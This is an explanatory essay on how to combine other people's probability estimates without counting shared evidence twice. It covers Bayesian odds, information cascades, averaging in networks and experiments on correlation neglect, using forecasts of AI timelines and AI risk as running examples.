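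### One report heard ten times

Suppose a listener starts at odds of 1 to 9 that AI will do most human jobs by 2035. A researcher tells her that it will, and she gives this opinion a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Nine more people then tell her the same thing, but all nine heard it from the researcher. If she gives each of them a ratio of 3 as well, she will have multiplied her starting odds by 3 ten times, or by 59,049, and will be over 99.9% sure because of one person's opinion.

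If the nine people repeated the claim without thinking, she should have stayed at 25%. But perhaps each of them compared it with something they knew, and would have kept quiet if it had looked wrong. If each would pass on a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 75% of the time, each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 90/75, or 1.2. Nine of these multiply to about 5.2, and multiplying by the researcher's 3 gives about 15.5. Her odds become 15.5 to 9, a probability of about 63%.

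The 63% estimate is right only if the nine people checked separately. If they all looked at the same chart and would all have drawn the same conclusion from it, together they multiply the odds by only 1.2, and her estimate should be 29%. The same ten opinions can therefore support 25%, 29% or 63%, and she can't tell which is right by counting them.

### When a follower's agreement counts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a test for this. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who has to choose between disagreeing experts and is tempted to side with the larger group. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write X for the guru and Y for a follower. What Y adds to X's opinion is the ratio:

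P(Y agrees | X agrees, claim true) / P(Y agrees | X agrees, claim false)

A follower who would agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong has a ratio of 1. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Even if Y isn't completely independent of X, Y's agreement adds evidence if Y would be somewhat more likely to disagree with X when X is wrong, as the people with the 90% and 75% rates were.

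Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, accepted that novices who side with the larger number of experts often go wrong, but rejected the principle that extra opinions carry no weight unless they are independent. He thought that Goldman's formal argument for the principle relies on an unjustified assumption, that Goldman's examples are unpersuasive, and that the principle's failure matters for how people should treat rumours. For example, the principle can fail because followers choose which guru to follow, and a person who can't judge a guru's claims may still be a good judge of gurus.

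The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), questioned how many real believers resemble Goldman's followers. Most people who rely on a source also monitor its reliability, would stop relying on it if they found a serious mistake, and take responsibility for the beliefs they form from it. She called this autonomous dependence and argued that beliefs held this way can still count when people disagree.

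These replies are compatible with Goldman's ratio, but they give reasons to expect it to be above 1 more often than the guru example suggests. The ratio is exactly 1 in an information cascade, where people copy those before them whatever their own evidence shows, but a listener who assumes that every follower does this will often be wrong.

Even followers who are good at choosing whom to trust can also add only so much. Suppose the listener thinks the researcher is as likely to be guessing as to be reliable. If she is guessing, the claim keeps its 10% probability, and if she is reliable, its probability is 40%. The listener's overall probability is therefore 25%. Learning that nine sensible people chose to trust the researcher might convince the listener that she is reliable, but this can raise the probability to at most 40%. Ninety more such followers could not raise it further, because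 their trust is evidence about the researcher's reliability, and she still has only one opinion.

### Evidence that comes back to its owner

Ann and Ben both start at even odds on a claim. Ann has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the claim, and Ben has evidence with a ratio of 1/2, which counts against it. Their combined evidence has a ratio of 2, so both should end at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

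Suppose Ann first tells Ben that she is at 4 to 1. He correctly combines this with his own evidence and announces that he is at 2 to 1. If Ann treats his announcement as new evidence with a ratio of 2, she multiplies it by her own 4 and reaches 8 to 1, or 89%. Ben's evidence was against the claim, yet hearing from him has made her more confident. His 2 to 1 already included her evidence, so to recover his contribution she has to divide his 2 by her 4, which leaves the 1/2 he started with.

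The error grows if they keep talking. Ann reports 8 to 1, Ben treats that as new evidence and moves to 16 to 1, and Ann hears this and moves to 128 to 1, which is over 99%. Neither has learned anything since the first exchange. Ben's original report of 67% was correct. The mistake was treating a combined view as if it were only his own evidence.

A third person can also count evidence twice, even if she has told the others nothing. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, describe someone who is 80% confident of a claim and has two peers who are each 60% confident. All three started from even odds and have separate evidence. Their odds are now 4, 1.5 and 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%. But the two peers meet first, combine their evidence, and both arrive at 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If the first person then hears from them one at a time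 and multiplies in both reports, she gets 4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or about 95%, because she has counted each peer's evidence twice.

Her two peers now share one opinion. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by giving each report half weight, which here means taking the square root of its odds. The two square roots multiply to 2.25, which brings the total back to 90%. She can make this correction only if she knows that the peers met, and colleagues seldom record their informal conversations.

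### Adding oneself to the average

Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that the tree is an oak, Beatrice thinks 40%, and their average is 60%. Adam may feel uneasy accepting this, because he has looked closely at the leaves and the average seems to leave out what he saw. So he treats 60% as the outside opinion, averages it with his own 80%, and settles on 70%.

Lewis explains that this is a mistake because a person's probability is a compressed summary of everything they think bears on the question. The average already includes Adam's 80%, which already reflects what he saw in the leaves. By averaging again, he gives himself three quarters of the weight and Beatrice one quarter, though he agreed that she was his equal.

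The imbalance is larger in a group. Suppose ten equally good forecasters each give a date for human-level AI, each date is typically off by ten years, and their errors are independent. The plain average is typically off by 3.2 years. One of the ten then gives half the weight to this average and half to her own date. Her date now has 55% of the total weight, eleven times as much as anyone else's, and the result is typically off by 5.7 years. A researcher who answers a survey and later adjusts its median towards her own view is doing this on a small scale. But if she has learned something since she answered, she should add it, because the survey doesn't include it.

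### An argument and the people it persuaded

A forecaster should change her mind when she reads a good argument. If she then learns that five colleagues hold the same view because of that argument, she may count it six times, once from reading it and once for each colleague.

If she followed Yudkowsky's principle that arguments screen off authority, she would ignore the five completely. If Lewis is right that she may have misjudged the argument's strength, she should give them some weight, depending on how unsure she is of her own reading.

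Say she starts at 10% that AI systems will escape human control. If the argument is sound, the probability should be 50%, and if it has a flaw she can't see, it should stay at 10%. She thinks these are equally likely, so she is at 30%. If she treated the five colleagues as separate evidence with a ratio of 2 each, she would reach 93%. But suppose an argument like this persuades 80% of such readers if it is sound and 60% if it has a hidden flaw, since a well-made bad argument persuades many people. Each persuaded reader then gives a ratio of 4/3 in favour of the argument being sound, and five of them together give a ratio of 4.2. Her confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 81%, and her probability of AI systems escaping control rises from 30% to 42%. Meeting more persuaded readers can't raise it above 50%, because that is all a sound argument would support.

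She also needs to know about the readers the argument didn't persuade. On the same figures, a reader is half as likely to be unpersuaded if the argument is sound as if it is unsound, so two unpersuaded readers give a ratio of 1/4 and almost cancel the evidence from the five who were persuaded. Unpersuaded readers often lose interest in a subject and say nothing, so if she meets only people who stayed in the field, she may hear from all five persuaded readers without learning that the other two exist.

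### Averaging or multiplying

Three forecasters meet, share what they know, and agree on a 10% chance of some event. They then do more research separately for a month, and each returns with an estimate of 25%.

If they found three separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 27. That takes the starting odds of 1 to 9 up to 27 to 9, so the right answer is 75%. If they all found the same piece and read it correctly, the right answer is 25%. Averaging gives 25% in both cases, so it ignores two thirds of the evidence when the pieces are separate.

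Multiplying the odds they report is no better. Each reports 1 to 3, and the product is 1 to 27, or less than 4%. This goes wrong because each report contains the 10% they started from, and the product counts that low starting point three times. When *n* people share starting odds of *s* and then gather separate evidence, the starting odds have to come back out *n* − 1 times:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ) / *s*ⁿ⁻¹

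Dividing 1/27 by 1/9 twice gives 3 to 1, which is again 75%. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of three friends in Southern California, where it is sunny four days out of five. If none of them has seen a forecast and each says there is an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, multiplying their odds gives 98%. Dividing by the shared odds twice brings the result back to 80%, which is correct because nobody has learned anything about Saturday.

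In that conversation, 80% is neutral, 90% would be evidence for sun, and 70% would be evidence against it. The same applies if a colleague says his P(doom) is 20%. If he began at 5% and found evidence that moved him up, his evidence has a likelihood ratio of almost 5 in favour of catastrophe. If he began at 50% and found reassuring evidence, the ratio is 1/4. A listener who knows only the 20% can't tell whether to raise or lower her own number.

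Salamon and Rayhawk's *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* gives an example with a coin. Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance that the coin is unfair, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times without the other seeing. Jane gets five heads and raises her estimate to 65%. James gets four heads and a tail and raises his to 39%. Their combined evidence puts the chance at 83%, higher than either estimate. Jane's flips were about 7.5 times as likely with an unfair coin as with a fair one, and James's were about 2.5 times as likely. The two ratios multiply to 19, and 19 times the starting odds of 1 to 4 is nearly 5 to 1. Although James's estimate is below 50%, his flips are further evidence that the coin is unfair, because they raised his estimate from 20%.

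Salamon and Rayhawk warn that this works only if the two sets of flips are separate. Suppose Jane and James saw four of the same heads. There were then only six flips, five heads and a tail, which have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, and the right answer drops to 49%. Jane and James would still give the same estimates of 65% and 39%, but the simple average of 52% would now be nearly right.

Easwaran and colleagues recommend multiplying odds as a rule of thumb when people have separate evidence and no shared prior other than even odds. They call the rule "Upco", for updating on the credences of others. It can leave everyone more confident than the most confident member of the group was, which they call synergy and regard as an advantage. If two people watching a horse race from different places each think there is an 80% chance that a certain horse won, both should become more confident when they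 compare notes. Multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or 94%, while averaging leaves them at 80%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) supports the rule for opinions about objective chances, such as a coin's bias, and credits Franz Dietrich with showing that multiplying in such cases in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

Averaging has another fault when a person does it one peer at a time, because the result depends on the order in which she meets them. If she starts at 30% and meets a peer at 50% and then one at 80%, she moves to 40% and then to 60%. If she meets them in the other order, she ends at 52.5%. This happens because the last peer she meets always gets half the weight. Multiplying gives the same answer in any order.

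People who share all their evidence can still learn from one another, because each may have misread it. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who study the same data. Each knows that the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and each is 75% sure that they support 60%, so each reports 55%. Averaging their reports gives 55%, and multiplying their odds of rain gives 60%. But their agreement is about how to read the data. Since they read the data separately, they can multiply their 3 to 1 odds that the data support 60%, which makes them 90% sure that they do. The chance of rain is then 58%. Adding more meteorologists who read the same data in this way could never raise it above 60%.

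Most forecasters of AI risk have read many of the same papers and seen the same test results, but they weigh this evidence separately. When they agree, a listener should be more confident than the average of their forecasts alone would justify, but less confident than if each had done a month of separate research.

### How many opinions ten are worth

Experts may share all, some or none of their evidence. Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation between the experts' errors, written ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

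Suppose ten forecasters all rely on one estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, and flaws in this estimate typically throw their dates off by six years. Each forecaster's own judgment adds a separate error of typically eight years. The squares of independent errors add, so the total is 36 + 64 = 100, and each date is typically off by ten years. The shared error accounts for 36 of the 100, so ρ, the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, is 0.36. Averaging the ten dates reduces the separate part from 64 to 6.4 but leaves the shared 36 unchanged. The total is then 42.4, a typical error of 6.5 years. If the forecasters' errors were unrelated, averaging would reduce the typical error from ten years to 3.2.

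Only 2.4 forecasters with unrelated errors would be needed to do as well as these ten. In general, if every pair of people has the same correlation, *n* opinions are worth this many separate ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten opinions correlated at 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent opinions. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of them can count as more than 2, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. Someone who has heard ten such people would learn far more from one equally good forecaster with different sources than from ninety more of the same kind.

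The formula also applies to odds, at least when the evidence follows a bell curve. If each of *n* people offers the same likelihood ratio, the group's combined ratio is that ratio raised to the power of the effective number of opinions. The table uses the earlier example of a listener who started at odds of 1 to 9 and heard ten opinions, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of opinions | Probability after hearing all ten |
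|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 97% |
| 0 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The nine followers who each made a small separate check gave 63%, which corresponds to a correlation of about a third.

Easwaran and colleagues suggest the same kind of correction, giving each of five partly dependent peers a weight of 3/5 if together they are worth three independent ones. They leave open whether any simple formula can handle correlated opinions in general. The formula for the effective number is simple because it assumes that every pair of people is equally correlated. Real groups have clusters, such as colleagues in one office who agree closely with each other and only loosely with everybody else. A listener can deal with a cluster by first working out how much its members' opinions should count together, then combining it with the other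 groups.

Estimating ρ is harder. Weather forecasters' errors can be compared the next day, but nobody can yet compare errors about when human-level AI will arrive. A listener can look at how the same people's errors on short-term AI questions were related, or ask them what they relied on. Either method gives only a rough value. In the table, changing ρ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the listener's estimate from 45% to 97%, and the choice between those values could easily be a matter of opinion. If she can't narrow ρ down further than this, she shouldn't claim to know how strong the evidence from ten agreeing forecasters is.

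### Making the average more extreme

Forecasting tournaments often use a correction in the opposite direction, called *extremizing*. After averaging a crowd's probabilities, the organisers push the result away from 50%, commonly by raising the odds to a power above 1. With a power of 2, an average of 70% becomes about 84%, and one of 30% becomes about 16%.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron and colleagues explain why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. First, each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows, and sensibly gives a less extreme forecast to allow for the rest. Averaging preserves this caution, even though the group as a whole is missing much less than any one member. Second, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so when the right answer is near one end, random errors mostly pull the average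 towards the middle.

How far to extremize a combined forecast depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If they all have the same evidence, no one has been overly cautious for lack of something another person knows, so there is no reason to extremize. Tetlock's project found that extremizing helped less with teams whose members had already pooled their information. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises had questioned one another before giving their final numbers, so the case for extremizing their median is weaker than it would be for people who had never spoken.

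For AI risk, it also matters which number we push the average away from. The three forecasters who began at 10% and moved to 25% had all found evidence for the event. Pushing their average away from 50% with a power of 3 lowers it to under 4%, while pushing it away from 10% with the same power raises it to 75%. Using 50% often works for tournament questions because they start close to even odds, but a question about human extinction starts far below that. A standard extremizing formula would therefore lower almost any group's estimate of extinction risk, even if every member had found evidence that the risk was higher.

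### Asking what the others will say

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Asa Palley and Jack Soll found a way to estimate how much information people share without tracing their sources. They ask each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. People know which information is shared and expect others to use it, so their guesses about others rely on it more than their own estimates do. The difference between the average estimate and the average guess therefore shows whether the private information supports a higher or lower answer than the shared information does.

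Suppose nine forecasters have all read a report that says human-level AI is ten years away. Each also has private evidence that is as reliable as the report, and this evidence points to twenty years on average. Each forecaster weights the report and their private evidence equally, so their average estimate is fifteen years. That average counts the report nine times. If the report were counted once, alongside the nine pieces of private evidence, it would get a tenth of the weight and the estimate would be nineteen years.

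Each forecaster expects the others to give half the weight to the report too. She can't see their private evidence, so her best guess is that it agrees with her own estimate. On average, the forecasters therefore guess that the others will say 12.5 years, halfway between the report's ten and their own average estimate of fifteen. The simplest version of the method adds the 2.5-year difference between this guess and the average estimate to the average estimate, giving 17.5 years. This removes more than half of the error, and the organiser doesn't need to know about the report to do it.

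The method depends on people not knowing what the others will say. If they have all seen the last survey, they will give its median as their guess of the others' estimates, and the gap between that guess and their own estimates may show only how opinion has moved since then. The method also needs estimates made before people deferred to one another. A forecaster who has already moved her date towards what she expects the group to say has narrowed the gap that Palley and Soll want to measure.

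### Correcting too far

Someone who has learned about double counting may start to treat all agreement as repetition of one opinion. She hears that ten people expect human-level AI by 2035, notes that they all read the same forum, and counts them as one. If the nine followers had each made a small separate check, her estimate is now 25% when it should be 63%. By the squared-distance score that Adam and Beatrice used, this mistake adds about 0.15 to her penalty on average. Counting the researcher's opinion ten times feels less careful but would have been about as bad, since it would have made her almost certain and added about 0.14.

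Another easy mistake is to use the correlation between people's judgments as ρ, which should include only the correlation between their errors. Ten good thermometers in one garden will agree almost perfectly from day to day because they are all measuring the same temperature. Using that agreement as ρ would imply that the ten are no more informative than one, even though their errors may be unrelated. People who are good at judging AI will also tend to agree with one another, whether or not their errors are correlated. Sharing a source doesn't show that their errors are correlated either, because an accurate measurement that everyone relies on introduces no shared error.

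People rarely apply these discounts evenly. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous will notice that the worried people all know each other, but may not ask how many of the unworried have adopted the view of a well-known sceptic. She has to check both groups for shared sources. If she discounts only one group, she will move towards the other's view without having learned anything about AI.

Often she won't be able to find out where people got their opinions. She then has to weight each possibility by its probability. If the nine followers only repeated the researcher, her estimate should stay at 25%, and if each made a separate check, it should rise to 63%. If she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, her estimate should be the average, 44%. Asking each follower what they would have thought if they had never heard of the researcher could move her estimate a long way in either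 direction.

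## How borrowed opinions spread through a group

The nine followers in the earlier examples repeated what one researcher had told them. But a group can also rely on one or two people's evidence even when every member reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen through an informational cascade, and the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year. Once a cascade starts, later members can't learn from what others do.

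### A village and a new seed

Suppose the farmers in a village decide one after another whether to sow a new seed, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer has tried the new seed on a small patch, and each trial has a 70% chance of correctly showing which seed is better. Farmers can see what their neighbours sow in the fields, but not the results of their neighbours' trials.

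Ann chooses first, based on how her patch did. If she sows the new seed, Bob can work out that her patch did well. He sows it too if his own patch did well. If his did badly, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that Ann and Bob have both sown the new seed, but her own patch did badly. If the seed is better, Ann's patch had a 70% chance of doing well. Bob then had an 85% chance of sowing it, with 70% from a good patch and 15% from a bad patch followed by a coin toss that favoured sowing. The chance that both would sow it was therefore 59.5%. If the seed is worse, the same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. Their two choices therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of the seed, and Carol's patch has a ratio of 3/7 against it. The product is 1.3, so she thinks there is a 57% chance that the seed is better, and she sows it.

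Carol would also have sown it if her patch had done well, so Dan, who is next, can't learn anything about her patch from her field. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob had made different choices, these would have cancelled out and Carol would have started afresh. When the seed really is better, each fresh pair has a 59.5% chance of starting a cascade in its favour, a 19.5% chance of starting one against it, and a 21% chance of splitting. The village therefore ends up wrong in 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%, of cases. In general, if each patch is right with probability *p*:

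chance of settling on the wrong choice = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

A larger village does no better, because the cascade starts early. After ten farmers, the chance that it hasn't begun is only about 1 in 2,500. A farmer who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so watching the whole village raises this by only five percentage points. If eleven farmers had instead compared their patches and gone with the majority, they would have been right 92% of the time. With 101 patches, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

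Having a slightly better judge go first makes the outcome worse. If everyone knows that Ann's patch is right 71% of the time, Bob should follow her even when his own patch did badly, and the whole village is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem.

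A cascade is also easy to break, because the farmers know how little evidence it rests on. A public test slightly less reliable than one farmer's patch is enough to make the next farmer consult her own patch. When patches are right 75% of the time, the village settles on the right seed in 81% of cases without public tests. An average of one public test per thousand farmers raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

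Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a possible real case of a cascade. In a New Mexico village, 60% of the growers had adopted a new hybrid corn by 1947, two years after its introduction. By 1949 only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. But eating the corn gave them a good deal of new evidence, so their opinion might have changed as much without a cascade.

### Numbers instead of choices

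AI forecasters usually state a probability or a date and often give their reasons, whereas the farmers see only a yes or a no. If the farmers could see each other's patches, the evidence would accumulate and the village would eventually choose correctly. The same would happen if each farmer announced an exact probability after hearing all the earlier ones, because the others could work out the result of the latest patch from how far the number had moved.

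People usually round their numbers, though. The 2021 survey considers people who must choose from evenly spaced answers and want to be as close to the truth as possible. If the only answers are 0%, 50% and 100%, Ann says 50% whether her patch puts her at 70% or at 30%, so nobody learns anything from her, and everyone after her says 50% too. With five answers, she says 75% or 25%, which reveals her result. By the same reasoning, a cascade then starts only once one kind of patch, good or bad, outnumbers the other by four. The group settles on the wrong end about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for yes-or-no choices.

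Rounding does more harm when each person's evidence is weak. If a patch is right only 51% of the time, 49 possible answers are no better than three, because one patch moves a farmer's estimate by one percentage point and the answers are about two points apart. Similarly, if a forecaster gives her P(doom) in multiples of ten, her listeners can't see evidence that moved it by three points. They may also learn more from her actions than from her stated forecast, and actions such as signing an open letter or leaving a job are as coarse as a farmer's choice of seed.

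Banerjee's model has cascades even though people can choose any number on a continuous scale. They earn a reward only if they choose the right number, with nothing for a near miss, so they have a reason to copy an earlier choice exactly. A forecaster who wants to be remembered for naming the right year has a similar incentive.

Publishing arguments can prevent a cascade only if people include the evidence against their conclusion. Carol could honestly explain why the new seed is probably better and never mention her own patch. Likewise, a forecaster who adopts the usual date may publish good arguments for it and leave out the observation that first made her doubt it.

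### When agreement is evidence against

Exact probabilities are easy to interpret when people speak in turn and each hears all the earlier speakers. In *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, Eyster and Rabin (2013) studied what happens when several people follow the same source without hearing each other.

Suppose a report gives a claim odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. Two forecasters read it, and each adds evidence of their own and ends up at 2 to 1, or 67%. A reader with no evidence of her own sees all three numbers. Since each forecaster moved from 5 to 1 down to 2 to 1, each must have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2/5. Multiplying the report's odds by both ratios gives 5 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.8, a probability of 44%. The reader should therefore think the claim is probably false, even though all three of her sources put it well above 50%.

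Eyster and Rabin call this *anti-imitation*. If the two forecasters' odds stay the same, a more confident report should make the reader *less* confident. They give the example of a tourist who sees locals queueing outside a café and later learns that the local newspaper gave it three stars, its highest rating. If the locals read the review before queueing, and it was better than the tourist would have guessed, she should think less of the café, because the review must explain more of the queue, and the locals' own experience less, than she had supposed.

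The effect can be large when more people speak at once. Suppose three people each announce 60%, and then three others, who have heard them, also announce 60%. Multiplying the first three odds gives 3.4 to 1, or 77%, so each of the second three must have found evidence against the claim to end up at 60%. Putting all six pieces of evidence together gives about 23%. (Eyster and Rabin give 25%.)

This correction is accurate only if the reader knows who followed whom. If the two forecasters never saw the report, the three opinions are separate evidence, and the combined odds are 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 to 1, which gives a probability of 95% rather than 44%. If the forecasters read the report but gave it only half the weight it deserved, dividing it out in full would overcorrect.

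Most people probably don't make the correction. Suppose two people speak in each round, and each multiplies their own evidence by the odds of the two who spoke in the round before. In the tenth round, each speaker counts the evidence of each of the first two people 256 times. Eyster and Rabin proved that if people overcount even mildly and never subtract, the group has some chance of becoming completely certain of the wrong answer, even if everyone also gives their own evidence far too much weight.

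Confidence therefore helps distinguish the two kinds of failure. In the village, a farmer in a cascade is between 57% and 88% sure, depending on her patch, and knows that the crowd behind her adds no evidence. If thousands of people are nearly certain based on what a few of them observed, they are counting the same evidence repeatedly.

In an example from Eyster and Rabin, doctors can see what their predecessors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. A good drug cures one patient in five and a bad one cures one in ten. In one version, a doctor who has watched one colleague adopt a drug and 31 others follow should still abandon it if it fails her first six patients. But if she treats every colleague's prescription as separate evidence, she may keep using it after hundreds of failures. Eyster and Rabin suggest that this is how doctors came to treat syphilis with mercury for about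 four hundred years, though they concede that it is still hard to prove the treatment did more harm than good.

### Averaging the neighbours

Forecasters who talk to one another are more likely to move their own dates partway towards their colleagues' dates than to multiply odds, and to do the same when they meet those colleagues again a month later. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modelled people who do this without allowing for repetition.

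Suppose four forecasters are equally well informed. Hana talks to the other three, who talk only to her. She expects human-level AI in five years and each of the others expects it in twenty, so the average is 16.25 years. Every month, each of them adopts the plain average of their own estimate and the estimates they hear. After one month, Hana is at 16.25. She has now heard everything the group knows and should stop updating. But the others have moved to 12.5, and she treats this as new information, although her own original estimate makes up half of each average. The four eventually agree on 14 years, which gives Hana's original opinion twice the weight of anyone else's.

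If Hana had 99 colleagues who talked only to her, her opinion would get about a third of the total weight instead of a hundredth. Her connections alone would give her this extra weight, even if she were no more accurate or persuasive than her colleagues.

DeMarzo and colleagues also found that in such a group, people's opinions on many separate issues end up on a single left-right scale. Repeated averaging removes most differences quickly, and the differences that last longest are between sets of people who hear little from each other. A forecaster's predicted date for AI could then predict her opinion on regulation, even if the two questions were unrelated.

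Experiments partly support the model. In *An Experimental Study of Persuasion Bias and Social Influence in Networks*, groups of four estimated an unknown value, repeatedly exchanging estimates through one of three networks. Participants gave too much weight to information from members with more outgoing links. In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) found that people also gained influence by listening to many others, which the model doesn't fully capture.

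### What people do in experiments

Anderson and Holt turned the village's problem into a game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn, and six students took turns drawing a ball from it in private and then announcing which urn they thought it was. Students earned money if they were right. In 56 rounds of the basic version, the early announcements leaned far enough one way that later students should have followed them whatever they drew. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds.

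However, people follow others less readily than the model assumes. Georg Weizsäcker combined the data from 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010). The average participant went against their own evidence only once it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. This reluctance cost them money, but people who act on their own evidence reveal more of it to those who come later. If everyone in Bob's position followed their own patch instead of tossing a coin, the village would be right 84% of the time instead of 75%.

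People can underrate others' opinions and still fail to notice when several come from one source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann asked students to estimate an unknown number from four equally reliable computer-generated hints. Some saw the hints themselves. Others saw the first hint and its average with each of the other three. If the first hint is 200 and the rest are 100, the best estimate is 125. The second group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150, and anyone who averaged these would answer 162.5.

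Participants could recover each hidden hint by doubling an average and subtracting the first hint, 200. Many didn't, and their estimates moved too far towards the first hint, while others corrected for it well. Most could do the arithmetic, and they did much better when the experimenters pointed out the overlap, so the main difficulty was noticing it.

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports a similar result with news articles. Participants read several articles that made the same economic forecast and one that disagreed. For some readers, the agreeing articles cited different original sources, and for others they all cited the same one. Across four experiments, both groups were about equally confident in the forecast, even when participants had just said that separate sources were more believable.

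These readers may have had a reason to give four named sources no more weight than one repeated source, since the articles didn't rule out that all four had used the same data. In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022), Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes made it clear to participants that the sources had worked from separate data, and participants then gave more weight to the true consensus than to the repeated source.

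Richardson, Davis and Keil (2023), in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, review research on when people notice that opinions aren't independent. In one urn study, people trusted a unanimous group as much when its members had heard each other's answers as when they had answered in private. In another, people became suspicious when three people had all based their judgments on the same ball. People also discount a witness who supports a friend's alibi. So people notice a shared observation or an obvious motive more readily than they notice that speakers may have heard one another.

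People may notice that one report depends on another and still fail to correct for it. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people one medical and one criminal case. Each case began with a 10% chance that a patient had a tumour or a suspect was guilty, and two investigators then reported that this was true. One was a novice who was right 80% of the time, and the other was a senior who was right 95% of the time. In one case, the second investigator had read the first one's report.

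On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 when the second investigator had read the first report and 11 when he hadn't. But their final estimates hardly differed, at 84% and 87%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The correct estimate for independent reports is 89%, so participants were close in that case. If the second investigator had only copied the first report, the correct estimate would be 31% when the novice went first and 68% when the senior did. For partial copying, the correct estimate depends on how much he copied, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much participants overestimated.

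Participants who perceived more dependence changed their estimates less after the second report, but perceived dependence explained only about 4% of the variation. Strittmatter and colleagues suspect that the investigators' unequal reliability distracted people. They base this on an earlier study of a plane crash with two equally reliable investigators, in which people gave independent reports more weight. Listeners who compare AI forecasters also have to judge reliability and dependence at once, usually without being told what each forecaster has read.

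### When less communication helps

Sharing all the evidence can also lead a group astray, even though the village would have done best if everyone had compared patches. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, showed this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) by simulating scientists who choose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist tests whichever treatment they think is better, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. They share results rather than conclusions, so nobody counts any evidence twice.

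Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed quickly, but they settled on the worse treatment more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours. This happened because the scientists tested only the treatment they believed was better. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 60%. In a trial of ten patients, there is a 17% chance that the new treatment cures four or fewer. If everybody hears about a few unlucky trials at once, they may all abandon it, and nobody will produce the results that would have changed their minds. In a ring, the bad news spreads slowly, and someone who hasn't heard it keeps testing the new treatment.

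Zollman's historical example is the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped it after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. In the simulations, scientists who started with very strong opinions also kept unpopular treatments under study, even when they all saw each other's results. But when a group had both strong opinions and few connections, its members could go on disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter.

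The benefit of a sparse network may be uncommon. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found the benefit mainly in small groups with little data and two treatments of nearly equal quality. When the problem was easier, fully connected groups were about as reliable as sparse ones and much faster.

Zollman's result also requires that people's opinions determine what evidence they collect. METR will measure the next AI system's time horizon whatever a forecaster believes about timelines, so she loses little of that evidence by agreeing with her colleagues too early. But research on an unpopular idea about how AI systems might fail or be controlled continues only if someone still thinks it is worth the effort.

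## How independent opinions about AI risk are

In an October 2022 EA Forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Sam Clarke wrote that few of the people who quoted a date for human-level AI seemed to have worked one out themselves. He suspected that they were treating one another's dates as independent impressions, when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". The number ten was only illustrative. He also worried that people would become too sure of dates they kept hearing, and that those who talked to each other most would converge for no good reason.

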